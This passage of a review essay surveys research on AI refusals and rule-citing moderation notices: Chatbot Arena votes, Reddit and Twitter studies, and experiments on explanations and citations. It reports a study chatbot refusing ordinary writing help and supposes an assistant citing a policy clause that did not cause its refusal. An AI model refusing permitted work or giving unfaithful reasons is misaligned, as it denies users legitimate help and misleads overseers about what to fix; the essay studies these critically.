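Participants also had no personal stake in the answers. A refusal means something different to a person who turns to a chatbot for mental health support and has no therapist to call. Ratings of general-knowledge answers are weak evidence of how that person would react.

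### Refusals that judge the request

Some reasons may make a refusal harder to accept. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. He used a classifier to sort the answers in 49,938 comparisons. Ethical refusals cited or implied concerns such as safety, legality or appropriateness. Technical refusals cited a limitation, as in "I'm sorry I do not have access to real time data".

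| Answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, after controlling for the models involved and for features such as length. He suggests that people see a technical limit as a fact about the system, whereas an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement of them. Zappavigna (2025) offers some support for this in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, an analysis of how chatbots word their refusals. The refusals open with apologies but tend to raise the social stakes of the exchange.

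The votes don't isolate that effect, however. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. That message contains no moral judgement and no reason. A technical refusal almost has to mention a limitation for the classifier to recognise it as technical. The ethical group therefore includes refusals that give no reason, which people dislike anyway. The refusals in the two groups also respond to different requests, and someone who asks for a live gold price may already expect a chatbot not to have one.

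Among ethical refusals, those closer in content to the user's prompt won slightly more often, by 1.6 points for each standard deviation of similarity. Longer refusals also won more often, by 9 points per standard deviation of length. That is a large gain for a group that wins 8% of the time, but Pasch seems to have calculated the standard deviation across all answers, most of which are ordinary ones, so it may represent far more text than anyone wants in a refusal. For technical refusals, similarity again helped (2.5 points), but length had no reliable effect. These results favour "I can't export the customer list" over "I can't help with that", but they don't show that citing a clause number would help.

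People were also a little more forgiving when the request was plainly sensitive. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. The tool hadn't flagged 70% of the prompts that received ethical refusals. The manager's request would belong in this unflagged group, which included requests for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games.

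A vote on two answers also can't measure what people do afterwards. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same platform to model both which model people choose and whether they make a risky request, since refusals can affect either.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, looked at refusals of entirely innocent requests. They built a chatbot that refused to help with ordinary creative writing, to see whether refusals could get writers to think about how much they rely on AI. In one example, a user asked for three outlines that would connect two paragraphs into a story. The chatbot replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", and then gave up to three kinds of explanation:

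- An opinionated one, that it was inappropriate to ask an AI for this because it "diminishes the creative process".
- A factual one, that as an AI it lacked the human experience to write a story that feels alive.
- A diverting one, with suggestions such as visiting a café for inspiration.

The researchers also varied the tone, which could be humorous, romantic, inspirational, critical or standard, and in some versions the AI asked about the writer's motivation before refusing. The 22 writers they interviewed did not agree on which version was best. Their reactions depended on the stage of the work, their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. Interviews with 22 people can't show how common each reaction is, but they show that a reason based on opinion may not persuade a writer who doesn't share the opinion. For example, a writer who thinks that outlines are drudgery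 has no reason to accept that asking for one is inappropriate. A participant in an earlier round said, "If I'm refused, I need a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable."

### Does citing a policy shift the blame?

A policy reason doesn't require the writer or the manager to agree with the system's values. As Li, Wang and colleagues point out, it attributes the limit to something outside the model. If people mind being judged more than being blocked, the refusal "Data Policy 4.2 requires a ticket" should cause less resentment than "Sharing this would violate your customers' privacy."

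People tend to resist AI as a moral decision-maker, for instance when a driverless car has to choose whom to endanger. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked whether people would be more willing to let AI uphold rules that others had already set. One of their examples is checking a clothing company's suppliers against a ban on forced labour. Across five studies, consumers evaluated AI more positively than humans in this role because they inferred that an AI had no ulterior motives.

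This might apply to the customer list. If a colleague in the data office blocked the export, the manager might suspect a grudge or a turf war. She would have less reason to suspect the assistant of either. Nyilasy and colleagues mention chatbots that refuse prompts under predefined rules as a familiar case of AI in a compliance role. But they mainly compare an AI with a human, not a refusal that cites a rule with one that doesn't. They also treat consumers' responses as judgements of whether a company's way of enforcing rules is legitimate, and someone can approve of impartial enforcement in general but still be annoyed when it stops her export.

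Shifting the blame also has drawbacks. "Our policy doesn't allow this" puts the responsibility on someone unnamed, which leaves the manager nobody to argue with. She could dispute an ethical reason on its merits. With a consumer chatbot, citing policy may shift little of the blame, because the company that wrote the policy often trained the model too.

Citing an exact clause partly answers this objection. The manager learns from "Data Policy 4.2" that the rule is her employer's and not the software vendor's, so she can find out who maintains the policy and ask for an exception or a change. She can't do this with a refusal that only mentions "policy", so a study of such refusals wouldn't necessarily predict how people react to ones that cite a clause.

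The cited rule also has to be the actual cause of the refusal. Suppose the assistant's general safety training caused the refusal and the assistant cited clause 4.2 anyway. The manager would take her complaint to the data office, which would find nothing wrong with the clause, and the people who could fix the model would never hear about the problem.

A vague rule causes a similar problem. Nyilasy and colleagues expect people to see AI as free of ulterior motives particularly when the rule is clear-cut. "No export without a good business reason" is not clear-cut, so an assistant that refuses under it has judged the manager's reason inadequate. Citing only the rule would hide that judgement. It would be more honest to write, "The policy requires a good business reason, and I judged that 'for reference' isn't one." That might well annoy her more, but she would know what to challenge.

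I think citing a policy is likely to help when the rule left the system no real choice and the citation is faithful. In other cases, it may still make people more willing to accept the refusal, but by directing their complaints to the wrong place. The evidence for the first claim is indirect, because none of the experiments above compared an ethical reason with a policy reason for the same refusal. The study of policy restrictions by Wester, Schrills and colleagues comes closest, but it compared styles of refusal.

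### What an experiment on exact clauses would need

Comparing a bare refusal with one that cites clause 4.2 wouldn't be enough. The clause also contains a next step, since it mentions an approved ticket, and people seem to like refusals that point them somewhere useful. A fair test would need at least four messages:

1. "I can't export the customer list."
2. "I can't export the customer list, because it contains personal data."
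3. "I can't export the customer list, because it contains personal data. You'll need an approved ticket."
4. The third message with "Data Policy 4.2" and the wording of the clause.

The difference in ratings between the third and fourth messages would be the effect of the citation. It could easily be small, for example 0.17 points on a five-point scale, a quarter of the gain Nahar and colleagues found for rare refusals. The researchers would need about 540 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, assuming each person rated one message and ratings had a standard deviation of one point. Nahar and colleagues had about 120 per group.

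The study would also need to include some wrong refusals, such as refusing a ticket the director had already approved, and give participants a way to contest them. If it measured only satisfaction, a clause that persuaded people to accept wrong refusals would count as a success.

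## What people do after a notice names the rule they broke

Online moderation provides the largest body of field evidence on verdicts that come with a rule as the reason. Platforms record whose posts were removed and what those people posted afterwards, so researchers can see how people behave after a removal, which ratings of a refusal can't show. Most of the research covers Reddit, where separate communities (subreddits) have their own rules and volunteer moderators. Few of these studies record whether a removal message cited an exact rule, so "explanation" below means any message that gives a reason for a removal, except where noted.

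### Who removes posts and who explains it

A Reddit moderator can remove a post by hand or set up AutoModerator, a tool that acts when a post breaks a rule the moderator has configured, so it is closer to a policy engine than to a language model. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million removal explanations from January 2021 to December 2025, most of which came from software.

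| Account that posted the explanation | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | 10,163,786 | 86% |
| Individual moderator | 1,074,185 | 9% |
| Shared team account | 557,065 | 5% |

The researchers counted an account as a bot if its username contained "bot" or "auto". A bot may also be passing on a moderator's decision. The 86% is a share of messages, so the share of decisions that software made could be lower.

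### Two Reddit studies from 2019

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts to see how explanations for removed posts related to users' later behavior. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have another post removed. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over explanations from bots. Many of the messages described the community's norms, so users plausibly learned something from them.

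Users who were told why their posts were removed may already have differed from those who weren't. Communities that explain removals may have clearer rules and more active moderators. The users may also have broken different rules. A moderator can explain a missing tag in one sentence, and the user can fix it in a minute, but a moderator might remove a stream of abuse without comment. Users who forgot a tag would probably have done better afterwards even without an explanation. Regression can adjust for such differences only if the data include them.

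The average effect also covers explanations of very different quality. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the study on a forum for Discourse's forum software, one user suggested giving people reasons they could act on, even if moderators only picked them from a list. Another replied that Discourse's notices already stated the type of complaint, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate". A further reply said that "inappropriate" needed a lot more structure, because an author might think the post was fine. Such categories are general reasons, and the average can't show how much more citing an exact rule would achieve.

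In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand the reason for it, and 29% expressed some frustration. Reddit did not automatically notify users of removals, and most communities chose not to, so some people found out only when they couldn't see their post on the community's front page. Users who had read the guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

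Their stated willingness to post doesn't match users' behaviour in the larger, 32-million-post study. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) reports that explanations in that study reduced users' later posting. The two samples differ, and people may also overestimate how soon they will want to try again. The drop in posting matters for any claim about learning, because someone who posts less has fewer posts that can be removed.

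Perceived fairness isn't evidence that the removals were right, either. The researchers had no way to check whether the 907 removals were legitimate.

### Comparing changes over time

*Balancing Acts*, a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu in the journal *Information Systems Research*, tries to deal with differences between users by comparing changes instead of levels. It covers about 10,000 users in 40 Reddit communities and more than 99,000 posts. The design, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of a removal as

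(R_after − R_before) − (C_after − C_before)

where R is the average for users who lost a post and C is the average for users who didn't. Suppose the share of posts that break a rule falls from 20% to 12% in the first group and from 15% to 13% in the second over the same months. The estimated effect is (12 − 20) − (13 − 15), a reduction of six percentage points. The starting gap between the groups drops out of the calculation, and so does anything that affected both groups equally, such as a clearer set of rules.

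Shan and Qiu found that users broke fewer rules after a removal and that their later posts received more upvotes. The effects were stronger when users received explanations or guidelines, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), an article from Qiu's university.

The calculation gives the effect of a removal only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. That assumption could easily fail. If moderators catch people in an unusually bad week, those people will tend to improve the following week whatever the moderators do.

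The result for explanations needs the further assumption that explained and unexplained removals are otherwise comparable. The design compares people who lost a post with people who didn't, but estimating the extra benefit of an explanation means comparing explained removals with unexplained ones. Communities that explain removals may again differ from those that don't, and their users may have broken different rules.

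### Separating the removal from the offence

ChangeMyView is a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) covers 22,788 comments that 43 human moderators deleted there between January 2015 and March 2018. A moderator usually replied to the deleted comment and explained how to appeal. In the paper's example, the reply also cites Rule 2 as the reason for the removal.

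A simple before-and-after comparison showed that people broke rules less often after a comment was removed, but also that their rule-breaking had been rising until then. People may write their worst comment at the height of an argument and then calm down, in which case the removal did not cause the drop.

The researchers avoided this problem by using the moderators' delays. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime.

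| Time | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Posts a rude comment | Posts a rude comment |
| 11:30 | Comments elsewhere | Comments elsewhere |
| 12:00 | A moderator deletes her rude comment | |
| 12:30 | Comments again | Comments again |
| 12:45 | | A moderator deletes his rude comment |

At 12:30, Ana and Ben have both broken a rule and had two and a half hours to calm down, but only Ana has had a comment deleted. If her conduct improves more than Ben's between 11:30 and 12:30, the deletion is the likely reason. This is still a difference-in-differences calculation, but here the comparison user has also broken a rule.

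Srinivasan and colleagues found 775 such pairs for comments in other discussions and 1,139 for comments in the same discussion as the offence. In both sets, the deletion significantly reduced the chance that the user's next comment broke a rule. With this design, they found no effect on swearing or on how persuasive or engaged the users were.

The result covers only one comment after the deletion, and only people active enough to comment during the delay. Those people broke rules more often than most. The result also leaves out people who quit, and users quit somewhat more often after losing a comment.

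Ana got the moderator's reply at the same time as her comment was deleted, so either may have led to her improvement. The method could separate the two effects if moderators deleted comments immediately and sent the reason an hour later. A simpler test would be for moderators to cite the rule to a random half of the people whose comments they delete.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe an experiment by Matias that tested showing people rules before they do anything wrong. It displayed the rules in randomly chosen discussions on r/science, a large community for science news. The announcements prevented unruly and harassing conversations. This suggests that a visible rule can change conduct, though people may respond differently when the rule comes with a penalty.

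A notice can also cite logs, showing people the evidence against them. Riot Games, which makes the online game *League of Legends*, has shown punished players the chat logs behind its verdicts. To measure what the logs add, a company would have to send all punished players notices with the same rule and penalty, include the logs for a random half, and compare the two groups' later conduct. None of the Reddit studies separates the effect of citing logs from the effect of citing rules in this way.

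### Bots, individual moderators and team accounts

Zhou and colleagues asked whether it matters who sends the explanation, what the user did wrong and how the message is worded. They gave each user a score between 0 and 1 for three possible reactions: "self-censorship" (posting much less), "resistance" (continuing to break rules) and "compliance" (neither of the two). The self-censorship score is

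P(self-censorship) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846)))

where x is the logarithm of the number of posts after the removal divided by the number before it, counting the removed post. Someone whose posting drops by about 84% scores 0.5, and someone who posts as much as before scores about 0.07. Compliance is

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance)).

Users who received their explanation from a bot scored highest on compliance, 0.045 above those who heard from an individual moderator and 0.078 above those who heard from a team account. They also scored lowest on self-censorship. Zhou and colleagues had no data on what users thought, but they suggest that people see a bot as impersonal and bound by rules, and so don't feel judged. This would fit Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that consumers attribute no ulterior motives to an AI that enforces rules.

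The compliance score barely reflects removals until they make up nearly half of a user's later record, because the resistance score stays close to zero below that point. For two people who keep posting at their old rate, one with no further removals and one with a later removal rate of 30%, the compliance scores are about 0.93 and 0.92. The bots' lead on this measure is therefore mostly evidence that people kept posting, and much weaker evidence that they followed the rules.

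Bots also handle easier cases. About 55% of their explanations concerned the user's account, for example that it was too new or had too little "karma", the score users earn from votes on their posts. The share was 15% for individual moderators and 18% for team accounts. An account that is too new will become old enough with time, even if its owner learns nothing from the explanation. The bots' advantage persisted when Zhou and colleagues compared removals within the same broad category, and it was larger for harmful or illegal content. But a keyword filter and a person reading posts will catch different kinds of harmful content, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sender.

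The wording results have a similar problem. Messages that gave causal reasons were followed by less resistance, and longer messages by more, especially for harmful content. Messages that used more connecting logic were followed by less resistance when the violation involved formatting, but more when it involved the account. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps when a violation is clear and the user can correct it. But it is just as possible that moderators write longer messages to people who are already causing trouble. Of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances tested, 33 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

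All 11.8 million cases came with an explanation, so the study can compare one explanation with another but can't show whether explaining a removal works better than saying nothing.

### When other people see the explanation

Reddit moderators often post explanations publicly, so people other than the author can learn from them. Jhaver and colleagues' bystander study looked at r/science, where people wrote all the explanations, and r/AskReddit, a question-and-answer community where bots wrote them. The bystanders were 4,890 users on r/science and 4,842 on r/AskReddit who had commented in June 2022 on a discussion with an explanation. The researchers matched them with users who had similar histories but hadn't commented on any such discussion, and followed both groups for six months.

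Bystanders later posted more than the matched users in both communities, and comments made up a larger share of what they posted. Their removal rate didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that an explanation shows people that someone looks after the community, which makes them more eager to take part. They also suggest that bystanders may learn the one rule they saw explained and keep breaking others.

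The increase in posting may be partly due to how the groups were chosen. Every bystander had commented in June 2022, but a comparison user only had to have posted at some point in the previous six months and might have lost interest in the community by June. Matching on earlier activity doesn't fully solve this, because of two people who were equally active in spring, one may have left by summer. The bystanders would then post more afterwards even if none had read the explanation.

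Users in Shan and Qiu's study seemed to learn to follow the rules from seeing other people's posts disappear as well as from losing their own. But the bystander study found no change in removals, so it remains unclear whether anyone except the person who broke a rule learns from seeing it cited.

### Fair treatment on Twitter

An explanation might also work by making people feel fairly treated. Research on procedural justice, mostly about the police and courts, finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they consider the procedure fair. They look for consistent rules, respect, a chance to give their side, and an authority that seems to care about their needs. A cited rule mainly helps with consistency, because people can check whether it was applied the same way in other cases.

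Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, tested this on people who had broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm in the previous 30 days. Twitter had notified them and made them delete the tweet before they could use the site again. The analysis does not distinguish decisions made by software from those made by staff. The researchers combined 10,487 survey responses with Twitter's records of violations over the following 90 days, during which 22% of respondents broke a rule again.

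Those who felt fairly treated were less likely to reoffend, but the link was weak. The paper gives the standardised coefficient as −0.05 in the text and −0.07 in a diagram (0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect negative one). The whole model, including past violations, explained 3% of the variation in reoffending. Agreement that Twitter had clearly explained why the tweet wasn't allowed had a correlation of −0.06 with reoffending, equivalent to less than half of 1% of the variation. Feeling respected had a slightly stronger correlation, at −0.09.

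These small figures don't show that fair treatment changed anyone's behaviour. People who valued free speech more were also more likely to reoffend, and someone who objects to speech rules in principle may resent the notice and ignore it. Only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation started the survey.

Katsaros and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tyler and colleagues as better evidence about cause and effect. In that study, people who were taught about the rules in the week after a removal were less likely to post violating content again.

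In the Twitter survey, 10% of respondents said Twitter had no rules about appropriate behaviour and 16% were unsure, although all of them had received a notice within the past month. Platforms therefore can't assume that people who receive a notice know which rule it was about, or even that a rule exists.

### From removed posts to refused requests

When an assistant cites clause 4.2 in refusing to give the sales manager the customer list, she has a practical reason to read the notice, because an approved ticket will get her the file. A Reddit user whose joke was removed may have no such reason. The manager's violation is also clear and correctable, like violations of the formatting rules in Zhou and colleagues' data. When a consumer chatbot refuses to help with something dangerous, the user has no equivalent step to take, and a fuller explanation might not change what they do.

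Procedural justice may carry over less well. Katsaros and colleagues explain that fair treatment matters to people partly because it signals that they belong to a group, and that people care more about outcomes when they deal with outsiders. The manager belongs to the company whose rule she ran into, but someone using a chatbot once to finish a task has little attachment to its maker. For that person, a fair procedure may do little to make up for the missing answer.

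Her later conduct would also be harder to interpret than a Reddit user's. After the refusal she might do any of the following:

- get a ticket before she next asks for an export
- stop using the assistant for exports and copy the list by hand
- describe the file as "account notes" and try again.

The assistant would log fewer refusals in the first two cases, and in the third if the trick works. To find out whether she learned the rule, the company would have to count exports with approved tickets and look for copies made outside the assistant. The explanation may help her evade the rule, since she now knows what the system checks. Jhaver and colleagues raise the same worry about removal notices.

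Telling the manager about the rule earlier might help more. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a Reddit trial that gave users guidance before they submitted a post. AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts from the treatment group than from the control group, and users reported fewer of the treatment group's posts. Removals by human moderators didn't fall significantly. Among users who posted during the follow-up period, those in the treatment group had posts removed by moderators 17.7% more often, perhaps because guidance had helped some poor posts past the automatic checks. An assistant could mention the ticket as soon as the manager starts describing the export. That would save her some time, but a drop in refusals still wouldn't prove to the company that requests had improved.

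Most of these studies count fewer removals as success, which makes sense only if the removals were right. Srinivasan and colleagues assumed that moderators never deleted an acceptable comment. By the same measure, a manager who accepted a wrong refusal based on the outdated ticket list and never asked again would count as complying.

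## Whether citations help people spot wrong verdicts

Suppose a company wants to test whether citations help people catch an AI assistant's mistakes. It could give reviewers 100 refusals, 80 right and 20 wrong, and ask which ones should stand. A citation might only persuade reviewers that a refusal is right, or it might give them something to check.

| Reviewers have | Right refusals accepted (of 80) | Wrong refusals accepted (of 20) | All refusals accepted | Correct decisions |
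|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 84 | 80 |
| A citation that only persuades them | 76 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 94 | 78 |
| A citation that they check | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 82 | 90 |

Reviewers accept ten more refusals with the persuasive citation but make two fewer correct decisions. They make ten more correct decisions with the citation they check but accept two fewer refusals, so a company that counted only accepted refusals would choose the worse citation.

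A reviewer who accepted all 100 refusals without reading them would be right 80 times. Reviewers who see no citation do no better, and those who see the persuasive citation do worse.

If r is the share of refusals that are right, and reviewers accept a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, then

decision accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

The persuasive citation raises acceptance of right refusals by 5 percentage points and of wrong refusals by 30. If 80% of refusals are right, reviewers gain four correct decisions per 100 refusals and lose six. The gain and loss would cancel out if the assistant were right in six refusals out of seven. Above that share, the persuasive citation would raise decision accuracy, although reviewers would still accept nine wrong refusals in ten. An experiment therefore needs to report acceptance of right and wrong verdicts separately, because overall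 accuracy depends on how often the researchers made the AI wrong.

### Explanations and links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, reported both. They gave 308 people in the US eight factual questions each, with answers from "Theta", a fictional language model. They prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI and made half the answers wrong. Some responses came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. The explanations were general reasons for an answer, and no response cited a policy or log entry.

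The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to the published rates.

| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right, if Theta is right 50% of the time | Final answers right, if Theta is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
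| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, and this difference was statistically significant (p = .002).

People who saw only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

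The last column is based on the assumption that people would behave the same way with a more accurate Theta, which they might not. If they did, explanations alone would do slightly better than links alone once Theta was right more than about 75% of the time. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about systems that are much more accurate than their users.

Participants thought responses with an explanation and no links justified their answers about equally well whether the answers were right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, these responses scored 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65.3% to 27.6%. A manager who gets a well-written but wrong refusal may likewise see no reason to ask about it.

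Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with Theta in 69.7% of these cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation of a wrong answer was consistent (p = .002). The contradictions arose by accident, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result suggests that details can help readers spot a wrong answer when they are able to compare those details with the conclusion. An AI that refuses to export a price list and quotes the words "personal data" from clause 4.2 gives readers a similar clue that the refusal may be wrong.

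Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people clicked in only 26% of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer in 37.0% of the cases where they clicked, 24.2% of those where they had links but didn't click, and 19.5% of those without links. So they still gave the wrong answer in most of the cases where they clicked. People who click may also be more careful in general, so the pages they opened may not account for the whole difference.

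The web pages also tended to contain the right answer, which a clause often doesn't. A wrong response could therefore conflict with its own sources, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer for this reason. If the assistant refuses the export after checking an outdated ticket list, the refusal conflicts with the current ticket record but not with clause 4.2, so a link to that record would be the closest equivalent to the web links.

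### Citations that nobody checks

Citations can also raise trust when hardly anyone looks at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with unrelated ones from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

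Participants trusted answers with citations more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, although the researchers had expected them to. Participants trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones, but the paper reports that even irrelevant citations raised trust. That advantage disappeared when participants checked the irrelevant citation. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 average for answers with no citation.

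Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). A check meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address, so participants probably read the cited pages even less often. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that sceptical people check more, which is plausible, but some people may have started to doubt an answer only after seeing an irrelevant address.

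The evidence for the effect of citations is also weaker than its p-value (p < .001) suggests. The test compared zero, one and five citations and treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, but they came from 303 people, each of whom saw the same number of citations on every answer. Someone who rated every answer highly was therefore counted about ten times.

The study measured trust, but the researchers didn't mark the answers as right or wrong, so it can't show whether a citation helped anyone spot an error. The results do suggest a risk, though. If the assistant cited a clause about visitor badges, people who didn't read the clause might find the refusal more credible.

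A real citation will persuade some reviewers and prompt others to check it. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of wrong refusals when they don't check the citation and 10% when they do. Suppose also that they accept 95% of right refusals whether or not they check. The results for the 100 refusals then depend on how often reviewers check the citations in the wrong ones.

| Citations checked on wrong refusals | Wrong refusals accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
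|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 78 |
| 10%, close to the rate in Ding and colleagues' study | 16.4 | 79.6 |
| 25%, close to the rate in Kim and colleagues' study | 14 | 82 |
| 75% | 6 | 90 |

Without citations, reviewers accept 12 wrong refusals and make 80 correct decisions. At a checking rate of 25%, citations raise accuracy slightly but also increase overreliance. Reviewers would have to check more than 37.5% of the wrong refusals for citations to reduce the number they accept.

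### Moderators who see the rule

The closest test of a rule citation is in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts, most of them hateful. They saw 800 posts with no explanation and 800 with the text of the policy rule that each post supposedly broke. The paper calls this text a "generic" explanation because it doesn't refer to anything in the particular post, but it is still a rule citation.

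The other 800 posts had tags that linked their words to the policy. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

| | Rule text | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | 0.02 seconds longer (not significant) | 1.34 seconds shorter |
| Change in accuracy | Not significant | Not significant |
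| Moderators who used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who preferred it | 8% | 84% |

Moderators took about 18 seconds per post, so the tags saved roughly 7% of their time.

The researchers also planted errors in each set of 800 posts. A tenth of the posts broke no rule but were explained as violations, and another tenth broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on these posts either. The moderators therefore don't seem to have been easy to mislead, but the rule text didn't help them catch the errors.

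Experienced moderators know their policy well, and 80% of them said they looked at the rule text only when in doubt. The sales manager may never have read the Data Policy, so she would learn more from clause 4.2 but would also be less likely to notice if the assistant had cited the wrong clause.

The accuracy scores are rough because crowdworkers supplied the answer key, whereas platforms normally treat professional moderators' judgements as correct. The tags were also better than software could have produced at the time. The best published model scored only 53 out of 100 on F1, so Calabrese and colleagues started from human annotations.

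For the customer list, the equivalent of the tags would be highlighting the column of private email addresses and labeling it "personal data". The manager then wouldn't have to work out which part of her file the clause refers to.

People without moderation experience seem easier to mislead, at least with arguments written to persuade them. In Wang, Hee and colleagues' *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), GPT-3 argued that each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, that it wasn't. A group of 2,400 crowdworkers rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5. The arguments gave general reasons and cited no policy.

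Tweets that weren't hateful got an average hatefulness rating of 3.16 without an explanation and 3.64 with an argument that they were hateful. Hateful tweets averaged 3.96 without an explanation and 3.57 with an argument that they weren't. A step-by-step version of the second argument had no significant effect, perhaps because GPT-3's reasoning was so far-fetched.

The paper also reports that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, but that figure probably overstates the effect. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority label from three raters who saw an explanation differed from the majority label from three raters who didn't. Two groups of three would sometimes disagree even without explanations, especially because the original annotators had been split on half of these tweets.

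When raters saw short arguments for both sides, the average ratings moved by 0.02 points or less. A refusal could also include a short argument for the other side. For example, after quoting clause 4.2, the assistant could add, "This doesn't apply if the file contains no personal data." Reviewers would then know what would make the refusal wrong. However, 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with the longest two-sided explanations didn't scroll to the end.

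### Explanations for other decisions

Before Kim and colleagues' work, many studies of decision support reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people defer to the AI more often.

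In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

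On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights of the words supporting that answer reached 88%. The one-point difference wasn't significant, and no type of explanation significantly outperformed the confidence score on beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions. When the AI was wrong about a beer review or a logic question, an explanation of its answer made people less accurate. The same kind of explanation helped with book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes in those on their own.

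People can find an explanation useful even when it doesn't improve their decisions. In a task using beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations by human experts called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

Confidence scores could also be useful for refusals, because reviewers could spend more time on the uncertain cases. A policy engine doesn't produce such scores, but a guardrail model may have classed the manager's file as personal data with high or low confidence.

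More recent work with language models gives similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. People's accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = .44).

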